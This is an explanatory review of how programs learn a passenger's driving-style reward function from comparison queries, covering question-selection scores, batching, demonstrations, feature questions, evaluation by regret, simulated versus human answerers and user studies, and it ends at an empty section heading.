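Alignment is a convenient measure, but it is hard to tell from an alignment score how a car will drive. The cautious and assertive users in the example have an alignment of 0.8 with each other, yet they make opposite choices. A program could therefore reach an alignment of 0.8 with its passenger and still overtake when the passenger would rather wait.

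Katz and colleagues report that in the user study that followed, the program learned similar reward functions for all participants, so the study doesn't show that the program could tell one person's driving style from another's.

### Questions that teach nothing

In 2019, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that volume removal can favour a useless question. They used a slightly different version of the score, the expected volume removed. If p is the overall probability that the user picks trajectory A, this is

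p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

because the answer A comes with probability p and removes 1 − p, and the other way round for B. The score is highest, at 0.5, whenever the program considers both answers equally likely.

Two identical trajectories meet this condition perfectly. Users can only choose between them at random, so each answer has a probability of 0.5 whatever the weights are. Either answer halves the belief in both the assertive and the cautious weights. This removes half of the volume, but rescaling returns both beliefs to 0.50. The question gets the highest possible score even though its answer gives no information about the weights.

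Bıyık and colleagues attribute volume removal's success to the search usually stopping at some nearby pair of trajectories and never finding the identical pair. The program therefore asks a more useful question than the one its score ranks highest. The choice model may also matter, because the proof applies to the standard one. If a program also uses the simplified formula above to score questions, either answer to an identical pair gets a value of 1, and the question removes no volume.

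Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by information gain instead. This measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the weights. It can be written as

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The term H(answer) is the program's uncertainty about what the user will say. The other term is the uncertainty that would remain if the program had the user's weights. It is high when the user finds the question hard. A good question is one that the user can answer easily but whose answer the program can't predict.

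When the question compares overtaking with following and β = 5, the program's uncertainty is 0.99 bits and the users' average uncertainty is 0.48 bits, so the information gain is 0.51 bits. If the two trajectories are identical, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the gain is zero. The table also includes an ideal question, to which the cautious user and the assertive user would certainly give opposite answers.

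| Question | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Overtake or follow | 0.49 | 0.51 bits |
| Ideal question | 0.50 | 1 bit |

Volume removal ranks the useless question as high as the ideal one and slightly higher than the useful one. Information gain takes about the same amount of computation, so there is little reason to accept this flaw.

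In practice, very similar trajectories cause more trouble than identical ones. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a user prefers it to move, anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half of the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

They tested both methods with simulated users on the driving task, two simulated robots and an abstract mathematical system. For each, they drew 100 sets of true weights at random. In all four cases, the learned weights aligned with the true ones faster with information gain. The simulated users, who made errors according to the choice model, also gave fewer wrong answers to the questions it selected, especially early on.

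In the study with people, 15 participants answered questions about the driving task and the tossing robot. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier, and they couldn't tell the two options apart significantly more often with volume removal. At the end, they saw the best trajectory according to each method's learned weights and preferred the one from information gain.

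This last comparison is the most convincing, because it tests whether easier questions lead to driving that people like better. Both methods may have benefited from having participants rank the features in plain language before the questions began. The ranking was meant to make their answers more consistent, but it may also have encouraged them to judge the trajectories by the same features the program used.

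Users can also be given an "About Equal" button. The choice model then needs another parameter, δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. With δ = 1, a person comparing two trajectories with equal rewards chooses "About Equal" 46 percent of the time and each trajectory 27 percent of the time. With the button, a pair of identical trajectories is no longer the best question under volume removal, but volume removal still learned more slowly than information gain.

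Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. The researcher sets a minimum gain for each question, and the program stops when no remaining question meets its minimum. In the example, the overtaking question is expected to yield 0.51 bits at first, but only 0.11 if asked again after the answer "overtake". With a minimum of 0.2 bits, the program would ask once and stop. Someone still has to decide how many bits justify taking a minute of a passenger's time. A choice between two trajectories can never provide more than one bit, which is a good reason to ask for more, as Basu and colleagues did when they also asked which feature was behind the choice.

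Later researchers largely adopted information gain. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, still offers volume removal but notes that it often presents very similar trajectories. But information gain doesn't require the trajectories to be realistic, so Katz and colleagues showed only trajectories that were the best for some list of weights. For each question, they chose two lists that were far apart from each other but both plausible given the answers so far. This method gives up some information to ensure that both trajectories show good driving by some standard.

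*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) also compares trajectories that are each the best for some list of weights, but selects them by regret, the reward a user loses when the car drives according to the wrong weights. In the example, the cautious user would lose 0.6 if the car overtook, and the assertive user would lose 0.3 if it followed. The actual method uses a ratio of rewards and accounts for how likely each list of weights is. The program asks about the pair for which mistaking one list of weights for the other would lose the most reward. This seems sensible for a car, because it doesn't need to distinguish between lists of weights that lead to the same driving. It would be less suitable for a researcher who wants to know the weights themselves.

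### Asking several questions at once

Designing each question from scratch is slow. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79.2 seconds per question on the driving task. At that speed, each of their participants would have waited more than three hours for the 150 questions they answered.

Bıyık and Sadigh reduced the time per question by choosing questions in batches of ten. Their program first generated 500,000 pairs of random trajectories. Before each batch, it scored all the pairs and chose ten. It updated its belief only after the user had answered all ten. This took about 5.5 seconds per question, or 14 minutes for all 150. The comparison with the slower method isn't entirely fair, since that method had to search all possible trajectories while the batch methods chose from a ready-made pool. They acknowledge this but point out that even with a pool, the slower method would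 have to update its belief after every answer.

Batches make each question a little less useful, because the program can't use the answer to one question when it chooses the next nine. There is also a risk of redundancy. If the most informative question is about overtaking with a narrow gap, the next nine on the list are probably about overtaking with almost the same gap. Bıyık and Sadigh compared four ways of choosing a batch:

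- Greedy selection takes the ten highest-scoring questions and ignores how similar they are.
- Medoid selection sorts a larger number of high-scoring questions into ten groups of similar ones and takes the most central question from each group.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same but uses only questions at the outer edge of the set, which tend to be further apart.
- Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the one with the lower score, until ten are left.

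Successive elimination did best on average on the abstract mathematical system and greedy selection did worst, but the four methods were too close to rank on the driving task. The original method, which synthesises one question at a time, also varied by task. It did poorly on a simulated lunar lander and on the tossing robot, probably because its search got stuck.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, extended this work. They scored individual questions by information gain instead of volume removal and added a new way of building the batch, based on determinantal point processes. These are probability distributions that favour sets of dissimilar items. For a batch of two questions, the score is

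q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ are the information gains of the questions and s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Suppose the program has already chosen a question worth 0.5 bits. Adding a near-copy, also worth 0.5 bits but with a similarity of 0.95, gives a score of 0.006. Adding a question worth only 0.4 bits with a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.038, so the program prefers the less informative but more different question. It builds the whole batch this way, one question at a time, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from a shortlist of 200.

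With 100 simulated users per task, the new method learned significantly faster than all the other batch methods on driving, the tossing robot, a robot arm and a simulated swimmer. On driving, successive elimination came next, roughly level with a general-purpose search for good batches, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection in that order. The ranking was much the same on the other tasks, but successive elimination was best on the lunar lander, so a researcher who tested batch methods only on driving would have picked the wrong one for that task.

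All of these simulated users answered without error, so the ranking might change with people, who make mistakes. In this work, only the 2018 study, which used successive elimination and volume removal, had human participants. Ten people answered 150 questions on the driving task and another 150 on the tossing robot. According to Bıyık and Sadigh, about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, although they judged this themselves. They also held the car's speed constant, so the program chose only the steering.

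As in the 2017 study, the participants' driving preferences were very similar, but two of the ten stood out. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. The second considered some collisions to be near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest this may correspond to a more aggressive style. It may also reflect how people read a small picture of two cars, since someone who thinks a collision is a near miss may share the others' driving preferences and disagree only about what happened.

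The 2024 article adds that the participants had been told to aim for safe and efficient driving. With the tossing robot, the same ten people were free to choose which of two baskets to aim for, and they divided into four groups with clearly different preferences. The method can therefore find differences between people. The similar results on driving probably come in part from the instructions, which gave everyone the same goal, so those results are weak evidence that people agree about driving style.

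### Starting from a demonstration

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combined comparison queries with demonstrations. Their program first uses a demonstration to narrow down the possible weights, then uses comparison queries to find the right ones among those that remain. Comparisons are slow to find the right region of weights, as Palan and colleagues point out, but accurate within it.

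The belief after one demonstration is proportional to exp(β_D × w · Φ), where Φ is the demonstration's list of feature totals. The coefficient β_D is separate from the β for comparisons because a person may be much better at choosing between two drives than at steering a car with a keyboard. A low β_D makes the program treat the demonstration as weak evidence.

This formula can favor the wrong weights because it rewards those that give the demonstration a high score, without checking whether they would score something else higher. Suppose the cautious user from the example demonstrates following. Following scores 0.3 with the cautious weights but 0.9 with the assertive ones, because the assertive user likes speed more and minds closeness less. With β_D = 1, the program's belief in the assertive weights would rise from 0.50 to 0.65, even though an assertive user would have preferred to overtake.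 Comparing the demonstration with overtaking would have lowered that belief to 0.40 instead. Later comparison queries can correct the mistake, but they must first offset the demonstration's effect.

In the simulated experiments, one demonstration and 10 comparison queries brought the learned weights as close to the true ones as a larger number of queries without a demonstration: 30 on the driving task, 35 on the lunar lander and 20 on a robot arm. On the driving task, three demonstrations were better than one only during the first 10 queries. On the robot arm, three were worse than one, which Palan and colleagues attributed to the lower quality of demonstrations on that task.

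The reduction in questions would probably be smaller with real drivers. A program produced the demonstrations by searching for the best trajectory under the simulated user's true weights, so they showed what that user wanted, apart from any flaws in the search. A real person who drives more aggressively than they like to be driven would lead the learning algorithm towards the wrong weights, and it might then need more questions than if it had started without a demonstration.

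Palan and colleagues also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question. If the user prefers one of the new trajectories, it replaces the demonstration in the next question, so at least one option is always reasonably good. This helped most when the demonstration was bad. On the driving task, 10 of these questions achieved more than 25 ordinary ones when the demonstration was poor, and about as much as 20 when it was good. They also found that the program learned as much from a full ranking of three trajectories as from the user's favourite out of five.

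The study with people used a real robot arm instead of a driving task. The arm had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Fifteen participants trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration combined with 15 comparison queries. They thought the robot did better with the combined method and would rather use that method again. They did not find it easier, though, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. Many also struggled to control the arm, which put the demonstration-only method at a disadvantage. Driving a simulated car is easier, so the combined method might have a smaller advantage there.

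*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) still combined demonstrations with comparisons but recommended choosing the questions by information gain rather than volume removal. Part of its evidence is a study with the same design as the 2019 study, with 15 questions from each method on the driving and tossing tasks, so that study adds little independent support.

By 2023, researchers were also asking people to rate the quality of the questions. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, 22 people answered questions on a website over five simulated drives for each of three methods, without knowing which method was which. They rated whether the questions covered the important points, whether the options were reasonable, and how well the car adapted and drove. The researchers also counted repetitive questions, which a passenger would notice long before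 a small improvement in alignment.

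## Testing the learning with simulated users and with people

Researchers usually test a learning method on simulated users before they recruit people, and some never recruit any. The experimenter fixes each simulated user's weights and must also give it a rule for answering.

The simplest simulated user always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Researchers call this user an oracle, and it corresponds to setting β to infinity in the choice model. A noisy user picks each trajectory with the probability that the choice model gives it. For the cautious user in the overtake-or-follow example, following has a reward 0.6 higher than overtaking. That user would follow every time as an oracle, 95 percent of the time with β = 5, and 72 percent of the time with β = 1.6.

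Experimenters often draw the true weights at random, as Bıyık and Sadigh did, which covers a wide range of preferences, including some that nobody has. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* draws weights equally from all directions and notes that some of the resulting users would want the car not to follow the road.

Simulated users are useful because they can answer any number of questions. In their 2018 study of richer questions, Basu and colleagues simulated noisy users with 20 different lists of true weights. They ran each of two methods 100 times per list, with up to 40 questions per run, for a total of up to 160,000 questions. When they repeated the comparison with people, ten participants answered 400 questions in total.

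### How far off is the program?

Basu and colleagues measured the program's error in four ways:

- The probability that the program gives to the true weights.
- The total probability that it gives to all weights close to the true ones. "Close" means a dot product above 0.9, which for weights of length 1 is an angle of less than about 26 degrees.
- The dot product of the true weights and the weights that the program considers most likely. For weights of length 1, this is the alignment that other studies report.
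- Regret, the true reward that the user loses because the car drives by the learned weights.

To compute regret, the experimenter takes a number of test scenes, n, and finds two trajectories in each, the best one for the true weights and the best one for the learned weights. The true weights score both:

regret = (1/n) Σ w_true · (Φ_best for true weights − Φ_best for learned weights)

The program can give the true weights a low probability even when learning has gone well, because it may spread the probability over many similar sets of weights. In one set of simulations, it gave the true weights a probability of only 0.016 after 40 questions, but gave the close weights a combined probability of about 0.8.

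Alignment is misleading in a different way, because the car can choose the wrong manoeuvre when the score is high, as the cautious and assertive users showed, or the right one when the score is low. Suppose the true weights in the overtaking example are (1.3, −1), just above the threshold ratio of 1.25 for overtaking. If the program learns (1.2, −1), the alignment is above 0.999, but the car follows. If it learns (10, −1), the alignment is only 0.85, but the car overtakes as the user wished.

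Regret is a more sensible measure in both cases. The second car has zero regret. The first makes the wrong choice, but its regret is only 0.02 because a user so close to the threshold hardly cares which manoeuvre the car picks.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* shows that in the two-car task, large sets of weights lead to practically the same trajectory, and then a small further change produces a different one. For 3,000 random lists of weights, the errors in the weights were spread evenly over the whole range, while the errors in the resulting trajectories fell into a few clusters.

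The same study tested whether regret or error in the weights better predicts how well the car will do in a new scene. The researchers created 40 simulated users and 200 estimates of each user's weights. They measured both kinds of error for each estimate in one scene, then made five new scenes by moving the other car's starting position. Regret in the original scene, as a share of the best possible reward, had a correlation of 0.92 with regret in the new scenes, compared with only 0.28 for error in the weights. With a longer list of features, including accelerations and the smallest distance to the other car, the correlations were 0.80 for regret and 0.27 for error in the weights.

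This is a good argument for reporting regret, but the new scenes were still very similar to the old one. In another task, a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable, and neither error predicted anything. Each feature concerned one area, so a trip that avoided an area gave no information about it. A driving feature that matters only at roundabouts would cause the same problem if the test scenes had none.

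Regret also depends on the search for the best trajectory. If the search gets stuck, the car drives badly even with perfect weights, so high regret doesn't always mean that the learning failed. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, therefore compare reward functions without computing a drive. One of their measures is whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of questions, and another is whether they rank a set of trajectories the same way. They also use these measures to choose the questions, to avoid asking about differences between weights that would never affect the result.

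### Asking which feature decided the choice

Basu and colleagues wanted to learn more from each comparison, so they also asked which feature decided the choice. They call the comparison and this follow-up question together a rich query.

To learn from the second answer, the program needs a model of how people give it. The assumption is that a user tends to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

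P(f) = exp(β_F × |w_f × ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β_F × |wᵢ × ΔΦᵢ|)

Here ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories' totals for feature f, and β_F is a separate rationality coefficient for feature questions. The paper's main formula takes the absolute value of ΔΦ_f alone, which would make a feature with a negative weight the least likely to be named. The version above follows the paper's formula for estimating β_F, which avoids this problem.

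Overtaking and following differ by 0.4 in speed and 0.5 in closeness. For the assertive user, with weights (2, −1), speed contributes 0.8 to the difference and closeness 0.5. For the cautious user, with weights (1, −2), speed contributes 0.4 and closeness 1.0. With β_F = 3.8, the assertive user would name speed 76 percent of the time and the cautious user 9 percent.

The program multiplies these probabilities by those for the comparison. Suppose β = 1.6 for the comparison and the user answers "overtake". That answer alone raises the belief in the assertive weights from 0.50 to 0.69. If the user adds that speed was the reason, the belief rises to 0.95.

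Multiplying the probabilities treats the two answers as independent once the weights are given. Users can therefore pick the wrong trajectory by mistake and still provide useful information by naming the right feature. The program also accepts combinations that make no sense, such as a user who dislikes closeness picking the closer car and giving closeness as the reason. Basu and colleagues describe a stricter model that accounts for such combinations, but they didn't use it.

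With seven features, a rich query has 14 possible answers, so it can provide up to 3.8 bits of information instead of one. The program chose its queries from the pool of 7,000, using expected volume removed. Each query shows the best trajectories for two of the 19 reward functions in one of the 40 scenes. The 171 possible pairs of reward functions in 40 scenes make 6,840 queries, which explains the size of the pool.

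### Results with simulated users

The first simulated users were oracles, and the learning program modeled them as oracles. Rich queries did better than plain comparisons on all four measures. The advantage was overwhelming for the probability of the true weights, less clear for regret, and only just significant for the dot product (p = 0.02). Someone who measured only the dot product might have concluded that the feature question was hardly worth asking.

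To make the simulated users more realistic, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot study with a few people. They estimated each person's weights, asked the person questions in new scenes, and searched for the value of β that made the answers most likely. The average β was 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also answered the feature question. For the feature answers themselves, β_F was 3.8.

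In the overtake-or-follow example, the answer "overtake" would raise the belief in the assertive weights from 0.50 to 0.69 with β = 1.6 and to 0.96 with β = 5.65. These results are only illustrations, because β depends on the scale of the reward, so researchers can't simply reuse one study's value in another.

The gap between 1.6 and 5.65 surprised the researchers. One likely explanation is that, for rich queries, the program picks trajectories that differ in only a few features. It does this to make the feature answer useful, but such pairs are probably also easier to compare. Participants thought the feature questions themselves helped them compare, rating this statement 6.0 out of 7 on average.

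Whichever explanation is right, β depends on the questions as well as the person. The choice model uses a single β for how reliable someone is, but the same kind of user had two values, depending on what the program asked. The estimates may also be too low, because the search for β treats the estimated weights as correct. If those weights are slightly wrong, some sensible answers count as mistakes.

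Basu and colleagues then simulated noisy users based on the pilot. Rich queries again did better on all four measures (p < 0.0001 for each), though the paper is inconsistent about the exact values used in the simulation (one caption gives 2 and 5 for the comparisons). The low p-values aren't very impressive, because with simulated users an experimenter can keep adding runs until even a trivial difference becomes significant. The size of the difference matters more. If the simulated users who answered rich queries also had the higher β, as in the pilot, they had the advantage of making fewer mistakes in their comparisons as well as giving an extra answer.

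The researchers next tested the effect of wrong assumptions about users. They fixed the program's β_F at 2.5 and varied how reliably the simulated users named the right feature. When users named features at random, the program learned about as well as from comparisons alone, and it improved steadily as they became more reliable. So the method doesn't require an accurate value of β_F, which is useful because a few pilot participants can't provide one.

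A more accurate model of the user doesn't always help, though. Basu and colleagues let simulated users answer "I don't know" to the feature question if all seven features were about equally likely. For one list of true weights, this raised the total probability of the close weights after 40 questions from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the researchers also included this habit in the program's user model, so that it could avoid questions users would skip, the total fell to 0.23. They suspect that the new user model interacts badly with volume removal, which, as later work showed, can give its highest score to a question whose answer provides no information. They tested only one list of true weights, so the result may not be typical.

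### Ten people and no known truth

For the lab study, Basu and colleagues recruited ten students who had been driving for at least a year. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 rich queries, and could skip feature questions. The program learned one set of weights from each type of question. Participants then saw ten new scenes, each with two trajectories, one for each set of weights. For each scene, they chose the trajectory they preferred and rated both on four statements, such as whether they would like to ride in the car.

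Participants chose the trajectory from the rich queries 74 percent of the time. They also rated it higher on all four statements, including whether the car did what they wanted and whether it combined safety and efficiency in the right way. They didn't seem to mind the extra work, and on average rated the usefulness of the feature questions at 5.8 out of 7.

In this comparison, each rich query takes more effort than a plain one because the user has to give two answers instead of one.

 

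The baseline also chose its comparisons by volume removal, and one that used information gain might have come closer. Still, this is the most useful kind of evidence in the study, because the participants judged the driving, not the weights.

The simulation measures couldn't be used with people, because nobody knew the people's true weights. Three of the four measures compare the learned weights with the true ones directly, and the fourth, regret, uses the true weights to score the drives. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why researchers can't solve this by asking people for their reward functions. An experimenter would have to infer the true reward function from what a person does or reports, which requires assumptions about how the person acts and reports. If those assumptions are wrong, the experimenter will never find out.

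With people, researchers therefore use two kinds of test. They can ask people which of the resulting drives they prefer, as Basu and colleagues did, or hold back some of a person's answers and check whether the learned weights predict them.

When people compare two drives, their choice shows very little if the losing car leaves the road. In the driving study described in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, the researchers restricted some of the weights when they created altered versions of a user's reward function, so that the alternatives would also drive legally. Even a clear winner may be a drive that the person merely dislikes less, so it helps to collect ratings too.

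Even a program that has learned a user's weights exactly can't predict all of their held-out answers. In the example, a cautious user with β = 1.6 picks overtaking 28 percent of the time, even though their own weights favor the other option, so a program with exactly the right weights would predict only 72 percent of those answers. If a program predicts 72 percent of a real person's answers, researchers can't tell whether it has learned everything it could or has missed something important.

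The result also depends on which questions the researchers hold back for testing. Ellis and colleagues recommend that the test questions resemble the situations where the robot will use the reward function. If people answer questions in a simulator but the reward function is meant for a real robot, the test questions should show the real robot's trajectories.

People also tire, which limits how much a study can ask of them. Forty questions, ten pairs of test drives and several ratings are a fair amount of work for one sitting, but they provide little data about each participant. With ten participants, one or two with unusual tastes can noticeably change the average.

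### When the simulated user obeys the program's own model

In most of these simulations, the simulated user answers according to the same choice model that the learning program uses to interpret the answers. Every update is therefore correct by construction, and with enough varied questions the program will find the true weights. Such a test can show which method needs fewer questions and can expose programming errors, but it can't show that people answer this way, because the results would be the same even if nobody did.

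A single wrong button press can mislead the program. Suppose one trajectory is better by 1 for the cautious user and the other is better by 1 for the assertive user. With β = 5, the choice model assigns a probability of 0.7 percent to a mistake on this question. If a cautious user presses the wrong button, the program's belief in the cautious weights drops from 0.50 to 0.007. A program that allowed for a wrong button press one time in ten would lower it only to 0.11.

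*Residual Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of simulated teacher. One follows the choice model and errs mainly on close calls. The other answers correctly, except that each answer has a fixed chance of being flipped, 10 or 15 percent in the experiments, however easy the question is. No reward function can explain some of the flipped answers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a wider set of errors from an earlier benchmark, B-Pref, whose simulated teachers can also be short-sighted, skip questions or call two similar clips equal. These tests are harder to pass, but the researcher still has to think of each error in advance.

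Consistent errors harm learning more than random ones. Chan and colleagues simulated people who consistently departed from the best behaviour, for example by looking only a short way ahead or overestimating their control over chance events. The program learned from this behaviour rather than from comparisons. When it treated a consistent bias as random noise, it sometimes ended up further from the truth than its initial belief had been.

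When the program had the right model of the bias, however, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In one traffic scene, a driver who plans well ahead does the same thing whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so their behaviour reveals the preference. Even a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than a model of random noise.

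Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even an arbitrarily small difference between a person and the assumed model can lead a program that learns from demonstrations to infer a badly wrong reward function. But their proof requires the person's errors to fall on exactly the actions in the recording, which is unlikely in practice.

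The encouraging answer requires a condition. Roughly, when an action becomes less likely as a weight increases, it must not become more likely again as the weight increases further. Then

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how much the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions respond to the weights. If researchers halve D, the largest possible average error also halves. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments, including one with recordings of people playing a lunar landing game. This is reassuring for anyone who has a roughly correct model. But the bound concerns the weights, and a small error in the weights can still put the car on the wrong side of a threshold.

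Researchers can also make the test less circular by giving the program and the simulated user different models. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, the simulated users made more mistakes on close calls, while the program assumed that every answer had the same 85 percent chance of being right. The program still learned well, which shows that the method tolerates this particular mismatch. Most simulations don't show that a method tolerates any mismatch.

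The most direct check is to run the same method on answers from simulated users and from people. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over a set of simulated robot tasks was 78.6 with answers from a program and 75.5 with answers from people. On one walking task, the score was 108.1 with the program's answers and 90.8 with people's. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also reports slightly worse results with ratings of a robot's behaviour from eight people than with simulated ratings.

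These gaps are smaller than one might fear, but the tasks had goals that everyone shares, such as opening a door, so researchers could score the result against a right answer. Driving style has no right answer, and a method that handles people's mistakes about a shared goal may not handle differences in what they want.

### Do people add up the reward?

The standard choice model assumes that people judge a trajectory by the total reward within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a trajectory leads. For example, they compare two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before it crashes. In the second, the car avoids a likely crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains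 no damage, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret. Here the word means the reward lost through the decisions in the clip, compared with the best decisions available at the time. It is the same idea as the regret of learned weights, applied to a single clip. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)]

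where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that moment on. With invented numbers, the two clips look like this:

| Clip | V(start) | Reward in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip is better by 5 on total reward, but the second is better by 50 on regret because its driver did as well as anyone could have.

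To test this on people, the researchers needed to know their reward function, so they taught participants one. Participants steered a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a dollar or two, and then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

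They scored each choice model by its average loss, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the answers people gave. Guessing 50 percent every time gives a loss of 0.69. The model based on total reward scored 0.62, which means it gave the actual answer a probability of about 54 percent on a typical question. The model based on regret scored 0.57, or about 57 percent. Regret therefore describes these people better, but both models leave most of their behaviour unexplained.

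With small sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, the program more often learned to drive the van nearly perfectly if it assumed the answers reflected regret rather than total reward. With larger sets, it learned to drive nearly perfectly under either assumption. The researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help the model based on total reward, so the comparison wasn't set up to favour regret.

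Knox and colleagues also ran the circular test on purpose, having each choice model generate answers and then learn from them in 100 random delivery tasks. The regret model led to good driving more often at every amount of data. This shows which kind of answer would be more useful if people could be persuaded to give it, but it isn't evidence about how people actually answer.

The argument seems to apply to short driving clips, although the delivery task isn't evidence about driving preferences because it had a set goal and no room for personal style. Two trajectories in a comparison query usually begin in the same place, so V(start) is the same for both and drops out, but V(end) remains. If one clip ends with the car closing in fast on a lorry, a viewer may reject it because of what is about to happen. A program that only adds up the reward within the clip would attribute the rejection to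 something else, such as a dislike of speed.

### How the question changes the answer

If people don't answer as the choice model assumes, researchers can change the model or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in 2026). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program learns a reward function from people's judgements and then learns to act on it. The study used the same kind of delivery task, and participants had again learned the reward function beforehand.

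In one experiment with 124 participants, some saw each clip's total reward next to it, some saw its regret, and the rest saw neither. Although nobody told them to use the numbers, both groups that saw them gave answers that fit the corresponding choice model significantly better. This wouldn't work outside the laboratory because anyone who could display the numbers would already have the reward function.

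Training people is more practical. When the researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate either total reward or regret, the groups' answers moved in the intended direction. But this shift didn't always improve the program's learning. The program did comparatively poorly with answers from people trained on total reward. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the total-reward choice model, in which different reward functions can lead to the same answers.

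The training also didn't always carry over to a new task. After learning on the delivery van, participants answered questions about a spaceship with a different reward function. Those trained on total reward applied what they had learned, while those trained on regret answered no differently from the untrained group. The regret-trained group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired them. The untrained participants' answers were already fairly close to the regret model, so there was less to gain from training.

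The wording of the question had some effect on the answers. The researchers asked three groups of nine people different questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved answers significantly towards total reward. The question about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but this could have been due to chance. In a version of the task with random events, a question meant to produce one pattern of answers significantly strengthened a different one, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

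The same effect could occur with questions about driving. People may think about comfort when asked "Which car would you rather ride in?" but judge as an examiner would when asked "Which car drives better?" Basu and colleagues had participants rate the drives on both what they wanted and what they would expect. Both ratings favoured the same method, but the researchers didn't vary the question that the program learned from.

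Training people would be riskier with driving style than with delivery vans. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues supplied the reward function and could hold it fixed, so they had grounds for attributing any change to how people answered. A passenger brings their own preferences, so if their answers change after training, researchers can't tell whether the passenger is expressing the same preference more clearly or has picked up a new one from the trainer.

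## How people want to be driven

Basu and colleagues (2017) tested whether people want a self-driving car to drive as they do. Participants rode with a disguised copy of their own driving and compared it with other styles.

### Riding with a copy of one's own driving

In the first session, the 15 participants drove a simulated 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway or turning at a traffic light. The researchers asked them to drive as they would on real roads and to treat speed limits as they usually did. At a later date, the participants returned as passengers and rode through some of the same tasks in four driving styles, in random order: their own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own, and avoided the phrase "driving style."

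In a pilot study, some people recognised their own driving from the simulator's quirks. One remembered having to stop at an intersection after pressing a stiff brake too early. To make people's own driving harder to recognise, the researchers adjusted the brake and the steering, changed the scenery and the other cars, and smoothed out some of the side-to-side wobble in the expressway recordings. The smoothing didn't change the distances between cars.

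The second session covered four test tasks:

1. The car ahead slows down, so the participant's car changes lanes and later returns to the right-hand lane.
2. The participant's car overtakes a slow one while another car approaches fast in the next lane, then merges back into steady traffic.
3. The car stops at a traffic light and then turns left.
4. The car turns right on a green light without stopping.

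For each task, participants rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Each participant's preferred style was the one they rated highest for everyday use, and if several styles tied, all of them counted as preferred.

The researchers scored how defensive a style was using features such as the time gap to the car ahead, the distance from the intersection when braking began, and the highest speed in a turn. They put all the features on a common scale, with higher values for more defensive driving, and averaged them for each task. For example, someone who starts braking one standard deviation earlier than the average participant but turns half a standard deviation faster would score (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 on those two features. Because the score is an equally weighted average, two people with quite different habits can get the same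 number.

On average, participants preferred a style more defensive than their own (p = .0121). When each task was analyzed separately, the difference was significant only in tasks 2 and 3. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task.

People also tended to prefer the style they thought was closest to their own, and on each task 80 to 93 percent gave it their top rating. In defensiveness scores, the style people preferred correlated at .86 with the style they thought was theirs, but the style they thought was theirs correlated at only .40 with their actual style. One participant, while being driven in their own style, said the car left more room than they would have. Basu and colleagues concluded that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

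### How much the result can bear

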